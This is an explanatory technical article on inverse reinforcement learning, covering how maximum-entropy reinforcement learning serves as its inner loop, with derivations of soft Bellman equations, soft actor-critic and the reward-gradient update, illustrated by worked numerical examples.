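# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as the inner loop of inverse reinforcement learning

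## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and the two nested loops

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, a numerical score for what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. An IRL algorithm starts from recorded behaviour, such as the routes taxi drivers take through a city, and looks for a reward that explains it. Engineers use the inferred reward to train robots and driving software, and economists use closely related methods to estimate what people want.

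Most IRL methods repeatedly run reinforcement learning as an inner loop. This inner loop is usually maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that earns high reward while keeping some randomness in its choices.

### States, actions and occupancy

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probability of landing in s′ depends only on s and a, not on anything earlier. The transition probabilities are the dynamics of the environment.

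A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The quantity that a reinforcement learner maximises is the expected return,

G(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

In IRL, everything in the MDP may be known except the reward r. Instead of r, the learner has demonstrations, which are an expert's sequences of states and actions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the expert is trying to optimise some reward, not that the expert succeeds.

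One more object does a lot of work in this field. The occupancy measure d(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times the policy visits state s and takes action a there, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ. If γ is 0.9 and the process never ends, the entries of d add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a policy distributes those ten units over the state-action pairs. The expected return is then just a sum of visits times prices:

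G(π) = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a), over all pairs (s, a).

The policy and the dynamics determine how often the agent visits each state-action pair, and the reward function assigns a value to each visit. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every possible reward function, even an unknown one, so IRL algorithms can compare a learner with an expert by comparing their occupancy measures.

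### Why not simply copy the actions?

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations. It treats them as a labelled dataset and fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. It needs no reward and no reinforcement learning, and when demonstrations are plentiful and the environment doesn't change, it can be hard to find a method that works better for the same effort.

Behavioral cloning works poorly in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear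 in no demonstration. Cloned policies also drift, because a small error takes the learner to a slightly unusual state, where its predictions are worse, which leads to a larger error.

The other obvious alternative is to write the reward by hand, which is harder than it sounds. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver on a highway trades off: following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a mild preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Of these properties, transferability matters most here, because a policy encodes what to do in one environment, whereas reinforcement learning can use a reward to learn new behaviour in a new environment.

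Economists often use estimated preferences to predict how people would behave under a different policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of the Danish car market. Denmark had long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate had varied so little that researchers could not learn directly from past data what a lower tax would do. They instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed how owners with those preferences would behave under other rates. On a much larger scale, Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes recommended under it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

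A 2018 robotics experiment described in the same survey is a stricter test of transfer because the body changed. Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. A policy from a pure imitation method failed completely, while retraining on a learned reward produced a new crawling gait. The imitation method also learns a reward-like signal during training, but that signal is tied to the old body. Fu's reward had a structure meant to keep it independent of the dynamics. Learning just any reward is therefore not enough for transfer, because of an ambiguity present in IRL from the start.

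### Many rewards, one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term degeneracy for the problem that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. The simplest example is a constant reward. If every action in every state gives the same reward c and the process never ends, every policy has a discounted return of c/(1 − γ), so every policy, including the expert's, is optimal. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a reward built from weighted features. Setting all the weights to zero satisfies the condition for the expert's optimality, but the resulting reward does not favor any policy over another.

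One can get rid of the constant reward by assuming that the expert also values randomness, as maximum-entropy methods do. Such an expert, paid the same for everything and with the same actions on offer everywhere, would choose uniformly at random, so any visible preference in the data rules the constant out. A subtler ambiguity survives. Pick any number h(s) for each state and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s).

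The agent gains h when it arrives in a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, only −h(s₀) remains, and no policy can influence it. So r and r′ rank all policies identically. Researchers call this change potential-based shaping.

In an MDP with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward table has 400 entries, but a policy has only 300 free numbers because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. Even if we know the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor exactly, the reward still has 100 degrees of freedom, which are the values of h in the 100 states.

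This matters only when the environment changes. Suppose a driver reaches a fork where the left road leads to a town and the right road to a quarry, and the driver's true reward is 1 for being in the town. Setting h to 1 in the town and 0 elsewhere (with γ = 1, for simplicity) gives a second reward, which is 1 for turning left and 0 for being in the town. Both rewards explain the driver's left turns. If roadworks then swap the two roads, a driver following the first reward turns right and reaches the town, but a driver following the second still turns left and reaches the quarry. The second reward depends on the old road layout and amounts to a copied action written as a reward. Rawat and Rust give a simpler example. For an expert who randomises in the maximum-entropy way, the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, log π(a | s), is a reward that fits the behaviour exactly but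 contains no information beyond it.

More demonstrations from the same environment do not resolve the ambiguity in the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) measures how strongly the expert's policy responds to a small change in each direction of the reward. In some directions the response is zero, so no number of trajectories can reveal the reward along them. Earlier work showed that observing the expert in as few as two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity up to a constant. Villin and colleagues actively choose the dynamics under which demonstrations would be most informative, and reach equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than their baselines.

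How serious the ambiguity is depends on what the reward is for. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = w · φ, such as speed or distance to the next car. The expected return is then w · μ, where μ adds up the features a policy encounters, discounted in the usual way. Abbeel and Ng observed that if the learner's μ lies within ε of the expert's, and w has length at most 1, then

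| w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert) | ≤ ε

for every such w, and so for the true one. A learner can thus match the expert's performance without ever finding the expert's reward. Someone who only wants good imitation in the same environment can live with the ambiguity. Someone who wants to carry the reward elsewhere, or to read off what the expert cares about, cannot.

### The algorithm

Nearly all IRL methods that keep reward and policy separate share one skeleton:

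```
r ← initial guess at the reward
repeat                                          # OUTER LOOP
    π ← policy computed for r                   # INNER LOOP
    gap ← expert's occupancy − occupancy of π
    r ← r, raised where gap > 0 and lowered where gap < 0
until gap is small
```

The third line is itself a loop. Computing a policy for r takes many sweeps over the states, or many thousands of practice steps, before each update to the reward. The outer loop then compares the expert's behaviour with the learner's. The reward was too low where the expert goes more often than the learner, and too high where the learner goes more often. Some methods compare features instead of single state-action pairs, and others train a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, but they all alternate between computing a policy and updating the reward. In the version that Gleave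 and Toyer derive, each round solves the policy problem exactly and then takes a single gradient step on the reward.

Economists were the first to use the two nested loops. In the late 1980s, John Rust devised the nested fixed point algorithm to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust describe its outer loop as a hill-climbing search for the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. For each trial value, an inner loop solves the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.

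Machine learning researchers arrived at the nested loops independently. Ng and Russell's algorithms picked a reward, from the many candidates, that separated the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng turned this into a loop. Their algorithm keeps a list of the policies found so far, finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms all of them by the widest margin, uses a reinforcement learning solver to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the margin falls below ε. They proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and tested the method on a 128 by 128 grid, where value iteration, a standard planning method, solved the inner problem exactly.

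Margin methods assume that the expert's behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives, which fits real people poorly. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled drivers, whose recorded routes are noisy and imperfect. It used a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions, in which better routes are more likely and worse ones remain possible. The companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), trained such a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers and used it to predict the next turn, the route and the destination. A later version of the approach, which properly accounts for chance in the environment, computes a maximum-entropy policy in its inner loop. The choice probabilities have the same formula as those in Rust's models, though economists interpret the randomness differently, as the result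 of preferences that the observer cannot see.

### When the inner loop became the expensive part

In a small environment with known dynamics, such as a street map or a grid, planning takes little enough computation to repeat. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, describe the computational burden of the nested loops as manageable in such tabular settings but significant beyond them. The Newton-type solver usually used in Rust's algorithm needs on the order of |S|³ operations per step, where |S| is the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by about eight. A robot described by twelve continuous coordinates has a trillion states if each coordinate is divided into ten values.

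For problems of that size the learner often has no usable table of transition probabilities either, so it has to find a good policy by trial and error, in a simulator or on a real machine. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is odd, because imitating an expert ought to be easier than discovering good behaviour from nothing, yet the algorithm reduces the easier problem to repeated rounds of the harder one. If the reward takes a hundred corrections, the learner needs a hundred training runs. The practice does help the learner, which experiences the consequences of its own mistakes during training, while a cloned policy does not. Rawat and Rust still count the difficulty of solving the underlying MDP among the main obstacles that economics and machine learning share.

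Researchers have responded by stopping the inner loop early, warm-starting it from the previous round or, in some methods, dropping it. Whether these shortcuts are safe depends on whether the outer loop needs the best policy for the current reward or only a fair estimate of the states that policy would visit. It also depends on how far off the estimate can be before the outer loop updates the reward in the wrong direction. The amount of computation and the number of environment steps and demonstrations required depend on how accurate the estimate must be.

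## The policy that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning computes for a fixed reward

While the inner loop runs, the reward stays fixed. An ordinary reinforcement learner would search for the policy with the highest expected return under that reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness and maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and H is the entropy of the action choice in a state:

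H(π(· | s)) = − Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), over all actions a.

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action in s and reaches its maximum, log |A|, if all |A| actions are equally likely. The temperature α sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth, and as α goes to zero the objective reduces to the ordinary one. The bonus also applies to future states, so a soft-optimal policy may give up some reward now to reach a state where it can vary its actions without losing much reward.

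### One state, two actions

Take a single decision between two actions, where the first pays θ and the second pays 0. If p is the probability of the first action, the objective is

J(p) = pθ + α [ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = α log(p / (1 − p)), and so

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ/α)).

With θ = 1 and α = 1, always taking the first action scores 1. Flipping a fair coin scores 0.5 in reward and 0.693 in entropy, or 1.193 in total. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.731 and scores 0.731 + 0.582 = 1.313. An ordinary reinforcement learner would take the first action every time for any positive θ, however small, whereas the soft-optimal policy responds by degrees:

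| θ | p at α = 0.5 | p at α = 1 | p at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.982 | 0.881 |

The first action has probability 0.731 whenever θ equals α, because the formula depends only on the ratio θ/α. Similarly, the best policy in any MDP depends only on r/α, since dividing J by α doesn't change which policy is best and gives a problem with reward r/α and temperature 1. For this reason *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) drops α from most of its formulas. An observer who sees only choices can therefore work out θ/α but not θ. If an expert takes the first action 73 per cent of the time, θ and α may both be small or both be large. An IRL method has to fix α by convention and learn the reward in units of α.

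In Rust's economic models, which share this formula, the agent adds a private random shock to the value of each action and takes the action with the highest total, rather than randomising its choice. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale α, the agent takes the first action with probability exactly 1/(1 + exp(−θ/α)). On this reading, α measures how much of the agent's motivation is missing from the data, not how much the agent likes variety.

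### From one decision to many

With several steps, each action also has consequences. Suppose we already know V(s′), the reward plus entropy bonus that the best policy collects from each possible next state onwards. The worth of an action is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

and what remains in state s is the two-action problem with more actions: choose π(· | s) to maximise Σ π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) ]. Now define

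V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α) and π*(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α ).

The definition of V makes the probabilities π* add up to one. Substituting Q = V + α log π* into the sum turns it into

V(s) − α KL( π(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π log(π/π*), which measures how far π is from π*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only optimal choice, and its value is V(s). Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, applies this argument to the last step and then works backwards in time. The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations.

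V is a soft version of the maximum. It lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus α log |A|, and replacing it with the plain maximum gives back the ordinary Bellman equation. The calculation has to use the soft maximum at every step, not only when the agent picks an action. Ziebart and colleagues, in their 2008 study of taxi routes, imagine three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share a first stretch and then split. The soft value of the shared stretch is higher by α log 2 because the agent can still choose between two roads at its end. The policy therefore enters it with probability 2/3, and each road gets 1/3. A model that computes ordinary values and only then randomises over them gives the two options at A equal value, so the separate road gets 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. On withheld taxi trips, the soft model's predicted routes matched slightly more of the distance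 (78.8 per cent against 77.3), but it gave the routes actually driven a clearly higher average log-probability (−6.85 against −7.91).

If the process never ends, there is no last step to work backward from. Soft value iteration instead starts from any guess at V, computes Q from it, computes a new V from that Q, and repeats. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. Their Q-values differ by at most γd, because the next state's value is multiplied by γ. Raising every Q by a constant raises the soft maximum by the same constant, and raising any single Q never lowers it, so the new values also differ by at most γd. Each sweep therefore multiplies the maximum difference between two guesses by at most γ, and all guesses converge to the same fixed point. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves the contraction for a wider family of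 bonuses. About 22 sweeps guarantee a tenfold cut in the error at γ = 0.9, and about 230 at γ = 0.99.

Since V has one fixed point, so does Q, and each state has exactly one best action distribution. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this uniqueness for bounded rewards. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) obtains it for any strongly convex penalty on the policy, so it doesn't depend on the logarithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning also has unique optimal values, but it often has many optimal policies, because when two routes tie for best, any mixture of them is optimal too.

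Near a tie between actions, a small change in reward can also change the ordinary optimal policy abruptly. If θ in the two-action example moves from −0.001 to 0.001, the ordinary policy switches from one action to the other, while the soft-optimal policy at α = 1 changes each action's probability by only 0.0005. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for α > 0 the optimal values are differentiable in the reward, which is required for the outer loop's gradient.

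### Soft policy iteration

Soft value iteration produces a policy only at the end. The practical algorithms are based instead on soft policy iteration, which maintains a policy throughout and alternates between two steps.

1. Evaluation. Hold π fixed and find its own soft Q-function by repeating Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) ].
2. Improvement. In every state, replace π(a | s) with a distribution proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α).

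In a simple example, an agent can stay, which gives a reward of 1 and returns it to the same state, or leave, which ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, suppose the initial policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. Policy evaluation gives V = 0.5(1 + 0.9V) + 0.693, so V = 2.17 and Q(stay) = 2.95, against 0 for leaving. Policy improvement then raises the probability of staying to 0.950. Evaluating the new policy gives V = 7.93, and the next improvement raises the probability to 0.9997, with V = 9.998. The optimum is 10.0005. Soft value iteration would need about 75 sweeps to get from 2.17 to the same accuracy, though each evaluation in policy iteration also requires solving a set of linear equations or running multiple sweeps.

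*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proves that the improvement step never lowers the soft Q-value of any state-action pair, and that with finitely many actions, alternating this step with policy evaluation converges to the best policy. Convergence is linear, with each round multiplying the error by at most γ, because one round of policy iteration raises the values at least as far as one sweep of soft value iteration from the same Q.

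Convergence can be much faster than the rate γ near the end. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, point out that the update is a natural policy gradient step of a particular size. For that family of methods, *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves linear convergence everywhere and quadratic convergence close to the optimum, where the number of correct digits roughly doubles each round. The stay-or-leave example shows this speedup, with errors of 7.8, 2.1 and 0.003.

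Entropy also speeds up ordinary policy gradient. With softmax policies on a table of states, the error without the entropy term falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so reducing it a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many steps. With the entropy term, the error falls exponentially, and the same reduction takes a fixed number of extra steps. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends the exponential rate beyond tables. The 1/t rate is for convergence to the ordinary optimum, and the exponential rate is for convergence to the soft one. Fast convergence to the soft optimum is a partial gain for someone who only wants maximum reward, but an IRL method that models the expert as soft-optimal needs exactly that policy.

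All of this assumes exact or nearly exact evaluation. *StaQ* (2025) analyses a variant that limits how far the policy moves each round and allows an error in estimating Q in every round. Its bound contains a term that shrinks like γ^(k+1) after k + 1 rounds, and a sum of the estimation errors that gives older rounds less weight. The effect of the starting policy therefore fades quickly, but running more rounds cannot make up for a persistently bad estimate of Q, because each new round adds a recent error.

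### Soft actor-critic

Haarnoja and colleagues' soft actor-critic (SAC) uses two kinds of neural network for problems with too many states to list in a table. The critic estimates the soft Q-function. The actor takes a state and produces the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over actions. While collecting data, SAC takes small gradient steps on both evaluation and improvement rather than running either to completion.

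To collect data, SAC acts with the current policy and stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay pool. For evaluation it takes a random batch from the pool, draws a fresh action a′ from the current policy at each s′, and forms the target

y = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ].

The bracket is a one-sample estimate of V(s′). SAC then adjusts the critic to reduce (Q(s, a) − y)². Since the formula holds for any stored action a, SAC can still use old data after the policy changes. An IRL implementation can also recompute the stored rewards after the outer loop updates the reward function.

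The exact policy improvement step makes the policy proportional to exp(Q/α), which a Gaussian generally cannot match. SAC instead reduces the KL divergence from the actor's distribution to that target, which is equivalent to raising the average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) over actions drawn from the actor. The target's normalising constant is intractable for continuous actions, but it drops out because it doesn't depend on the actor. SAC writes each action as a smooth function of the actor's output and random noise, so the critic's gradient gives the direction in which to shift the action.

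Two additions keep training steady. The target y is computed with a slow-moving average of the critic's weights, so it changes slowly as the critic is updated. SAC also trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates, because an actor trained on a single critic learns to favour actions whose value that critic overestimates.

The convergence theorem covers soft policy iteration with finitely many actions and doesn't extend to the networks. The Gaussian is another limitation because it has only one peak, so it can't represent the two-peaked soft-optimal policy that arises when steering left and steering right around an obstacle are equally good. The Gaussian is exact in one continuous case, with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards, where Q is quadratic in the action. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) solve this case in closed form in *Modeling Interaction via the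 Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*.

SAC nonetheless worked well on the control benchmarks of 2018, roughly equalling its rivals on easy tasks and beating them by a wide margin on hard ones, such as controlling a simulated humanoid. A small four-legged robot trained with SAC on real hardware learned to walk in 160,000 control steps, or about two hours, and then coped with slopes and steps it had not met in training.

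The 2018 version of SAC tunes α automatically, which can cause problems inside IRL. The user sets a target for the average entropy, and the algorithm lowers α when the policy is more random than the target and raises it when the policy is less random. This saves a lot of trial and error with a hand-written reward, but it cancels the scale of a learned one. Multiplying every reward by ten makes α settle at ten times its old value and leaves the policy unchanged. In the two-action example, a target entropy of 0.582 produces p = 0.731 for every positive θ. If the expert takes the first action 90 per cent of the time, the outer loop can raise θ indefinitely without bringing the learner any closer to the expert.

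### A reference policy in place of entropy

The entropy bonus treats the uniform policy as the natural default. Often a better default is available, such as a policy cloned from the demonstrations. The KL-regularised version charges the agent for departing from a reference policy π_ref:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − α KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π_ref(· | sₜ) ) ) ].

The derivation goes through as before, with the reference as a weight:

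For a fixed reward, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning computes the policy π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α ), where V(s) = α log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α).

*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* uses this setting, so the contraction and the unique optimum hold here too. In the two-action example, the reward multiplies the reference policy's odds of taking the first action by exp(θ/α). If the reference policy takes that action with probability 0.1, setting θ = α raises the probability only to 0.23. If the reference policy never takes it, the probability stays at zero for any finite reward.

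With a uniform reference over |A| actions, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log |A| − H(π), so subtracting the KL penalty is the same as adding the entropy bonus and subtracting a constant α log |A| at each step. If every state has the same number of actions and the process runs forever, these constants add up to α log |A| / (1 − γ) for every policy, and both versions have the same best policy. If the agent can end the episode early, the total depends on when it leaves, and the two versions can give different policies, as they do in the stay-or-leave example.

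Splitting the KL term shows that the penalised problem with reward r is the entropy problem with reward r + α log π_ref(a | s), so a non-uniform reference policy adds no new kind of behaviour. Levine uses this to justify leaving the reference out of the derivation. Including a reference does change what an inferred reward means, because the reward then accounts only for the expert's departures from the reference. A reward learned with one reference will therefore give different behaviour when paired with another.

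### Choosing an action is not choosing its outcome

The bonus in J counts only the randomness in the agent's actions. This quantity, called causal entropy, is the uncertainty of each action given what the agent has seen by then, summed over time. Ziebart and colleagues introduced it to IRL in 2010. Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of whole trajectories into causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions, so maximising trajectory entropy also rewards actions with unpredictable results.

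The original 2008 method assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, each trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(total reward), which agrees exactly with the soft Bellman equations. Ziebart and colleagues found the full calculation intractable for stochastic environments, so they assumed that random transitions have a limited effect on behaviour and approximated each trajectory's weight by exp(total reward) times the probability of its transitions.

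The trajectory model wrongly favors a gamble over a safe action with the same expected reward. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 1 and the gamble gives 0 or 2 with equal odds, and let α = 1. In the causal model both actions have Q = 1, so the agent gambles with probability 0.5. In the trajectory model the safe action has weight exp(1) = 2.72 and the gamble has weight 0.5 exp(0) + 0.5 exp(2) = 4.19, so the agent gambles with probability 4.19/6.91, or about 0.61.

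| Outcome | Causal model | Trajectory model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action, pays 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Gamble, pays 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Gamble, pays 2 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The trajectory model's value in the last row is impossible. It puts the probability of winning above one half, but an agent that always gambled would win only half the time. The model works as if the agent could partly choose the outcome of the gamble. In the Bellman equations, it replaces the expected next value E[V(s′)] with α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)], which the best outcomes dominate. Lowering the temperature makes this worse. At α = 0.5 the trajectory model gambles with probability 0.79, and this probability approaches 1 as α approaches zero, while the causal model's stays at 0.5.

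The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this optimism bias with a lottery win. Gleave and Toyer use a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise brings a penalty of 100. The trajectory model can give this shortcut a higher probability than a safe road. An observer who fits rewards with such a model will misread people's preferences. If an expert takes the safe action half the time, the fitted model must assign that action a value of log 4.19 = 1.43 instead of 1, which overstates how much the expert likes it.

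Levine removes the error by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and optimising only the policy, which recovers the soft Bellman equations. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) calls the earlier derivation for random environments heuristic and rebuilds the trajectory model as the minimiser of a KL divergence. The causal version is also guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case log-loss consistent with the expert's average features, among all predictors that use only the information available at each moment. Ziebart and colleagues note that the 2008 treatment of random environments lacks this guarantee.

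None of this affected the taxi study, which modelled Pittsburgh's roads as a deterministic network of more than 300,000 road segments, where a given turn always leads to the same road. The distinction matters more for later methods that learn from samples in unknown environments. Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning, which estimates the reward gradient from sampled trajectories, is based on the trajectory model, and that many of the main results for adversarial IRL also hold only when the dynamics are deterministic.

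## How the policy drives the reward update

The outer loop's comparison of expert and learner gives the exact gradient of the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, as long as the learner follows the soft-optimal policy for the current reward.

### From likelihood to a difference of averages

Let r_θ be a reward with adjustable parameters θ, such as feature weights or the weights of a neural network, and let π_θ be its soft-optimal policy. The fit to the demonstrations is

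L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

With γ = 1 this is the expected log-probability of the expert's actions. With γ below 1, later actions count for less. Gleave and Toyer point out that the discounted version no longer corresponds to a proper probability distribution, but they keep it because it matches the discounted return. The transition probabilities also affect how likely a trajectory is, but they don't depend on θ, so they don't contribute to the gradient.

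The soft Bellman equations give α log π_θ(a | s) = Q_θ(s, a) − V_θ(s), with Q_θ(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + γ E[V_θ(s′)]. Substituting both into L gives

α L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ ( r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + γ V_θ(sₜ₊₁) − V_θ(sₜ) ) ].

The value of each state after the first appears twice, with a plus sign when the expert arrives and a minus sign when the expert leaves. Everything cancels except the first state:

α L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E[ V_θ(s₀) ].

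A reward fits well if the expert's return under it is close to the best soft value from the same starting states. Raising the reward everywhere does not help, because the soft value rises too.

It remains to differentiate V_θ, which is a soft maximum of the Q-values. The derivative of a soft maximum is a weighted average of the derivatives of its inputs, and the weights are the soft-optimal action probabilities:

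∇V_θ(s) = Σ π_θ(a | s) ( ∇r_θ(s, a) + γ E[∇V_θ(s′)] ), over all actions a.

Applying the same formula to s′, and to each later state, adds up the reward gradients along a trajectory that follows π_θ. The result is

**α ∇L(θ) = E_expert[ Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_π_θ[ Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ].**

If the reward is a table with one entry per state-action pair, the right-hand side is the expert's occupancy measure minus the learner's. If the reward is linear in features, the right-hand side is the expert's expected features minus the learner's.

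Changing θ also changes π_θ, but the formula contains no derivative of the policy because V_θ is a maximum over policies. Near that maximum, a small change in the policy changes the objective only to second order.

### What a half-trained policy does to the update

That shortcut fails if the inner loop stops early. The learner then follows a policy π other than π_θ, so its trajectories estimate the average reward gradient under π. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) identifies this mismatch as the source of bias in methods that update the policy only once per reward step. Collecting more trajectories from π reduces the noise in the estimate but not the bias.

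In the stay-or-leave example, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the bias can reverse the direction of the reward update. Suppose the expert stays 95 per cent of the time, which gives about 6.6 discounted stays per episode, and the current reward estimate for staying is 1. The soft-optimal policy for that reward almost never leaves and makes 10.0 discounted stays, so the correct update lowers the reward. An untrained policy that stays half the time makes only 0.9, so the outer loop raises the reward instead.

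After one round of soft policy iteration, the learner stays 95 per cent of the time. The gap between learner and expert is then almost zero, but only because the learner's training is unfinished. An outer loop that stopped there would accept a reward of 1, although the reward that makes this behaviour soft-optimal is about 0.25.

Zeng and colleagues keep the bias small by changing the reward slowly enough that the policy stays close to optimal for the current reward.

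### A soft and an ordinary inner loop on the same data

The choice between entropy-regularised and ordinary reinforcement learning also changes the update, even when the inner loop runs to completion. Take the single decision again, where the first action pays θ and the second pays 0, and let α = 1. The expert takes the first action 80 per cent of the time. The reward gradient is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the update is the difference between two frequencies:

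∇L(θ) = 0.8 − p(θ), with p(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)).

The update is zero when exp(θ) = 4, or θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. An ordinary reward-maximiser always or never takes the first action, depending on the sign of θ, so the same formula gives quite different updates.

| θ | Soft p | Update with soft p | Ordinary p | Update with ordinary p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | +0.531 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | +0.178 | 1 | −0.2 |
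| 1.39 | 0.800 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.953 | −0.153 | 1 | −0.2 |

The soft updates shrink as θ approaches 1.39. With a step size of 1, each update near the solution removes about 16 per cent of the remaining error.

The ordinary updates never shrink. With a step size of 0.1, the reward θ starts at 0.05, goes through 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.07, and then returns to 0.05. The learner takes the first action in four of these five rounds and the second action in the other. Over the cycle, it takes the first action 80 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the expert, but no single policy in the cycle resembles the expert's. To use the result, one has to store the policies and draw one at random at the start of each episode.

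The reward is even less useful. Smaller steps only bring θ closer to zero, where both actions are equally good. An ordinary maximiser mixes two actions only if they tie, so the method removes the preference it was meant to find. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, say this difficulty arises because an ordinary optimal action does not vary smoothly with the reward.

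Likelihood doesn't help here either, because for any nonzero θ the ordinary policy gives probability zero to one of the two actions the expert takes, so the log-likelihood is minus infinity. The entropy model gives every action a nonzero probability, which Gleave and Toyer describe as a way to treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes.

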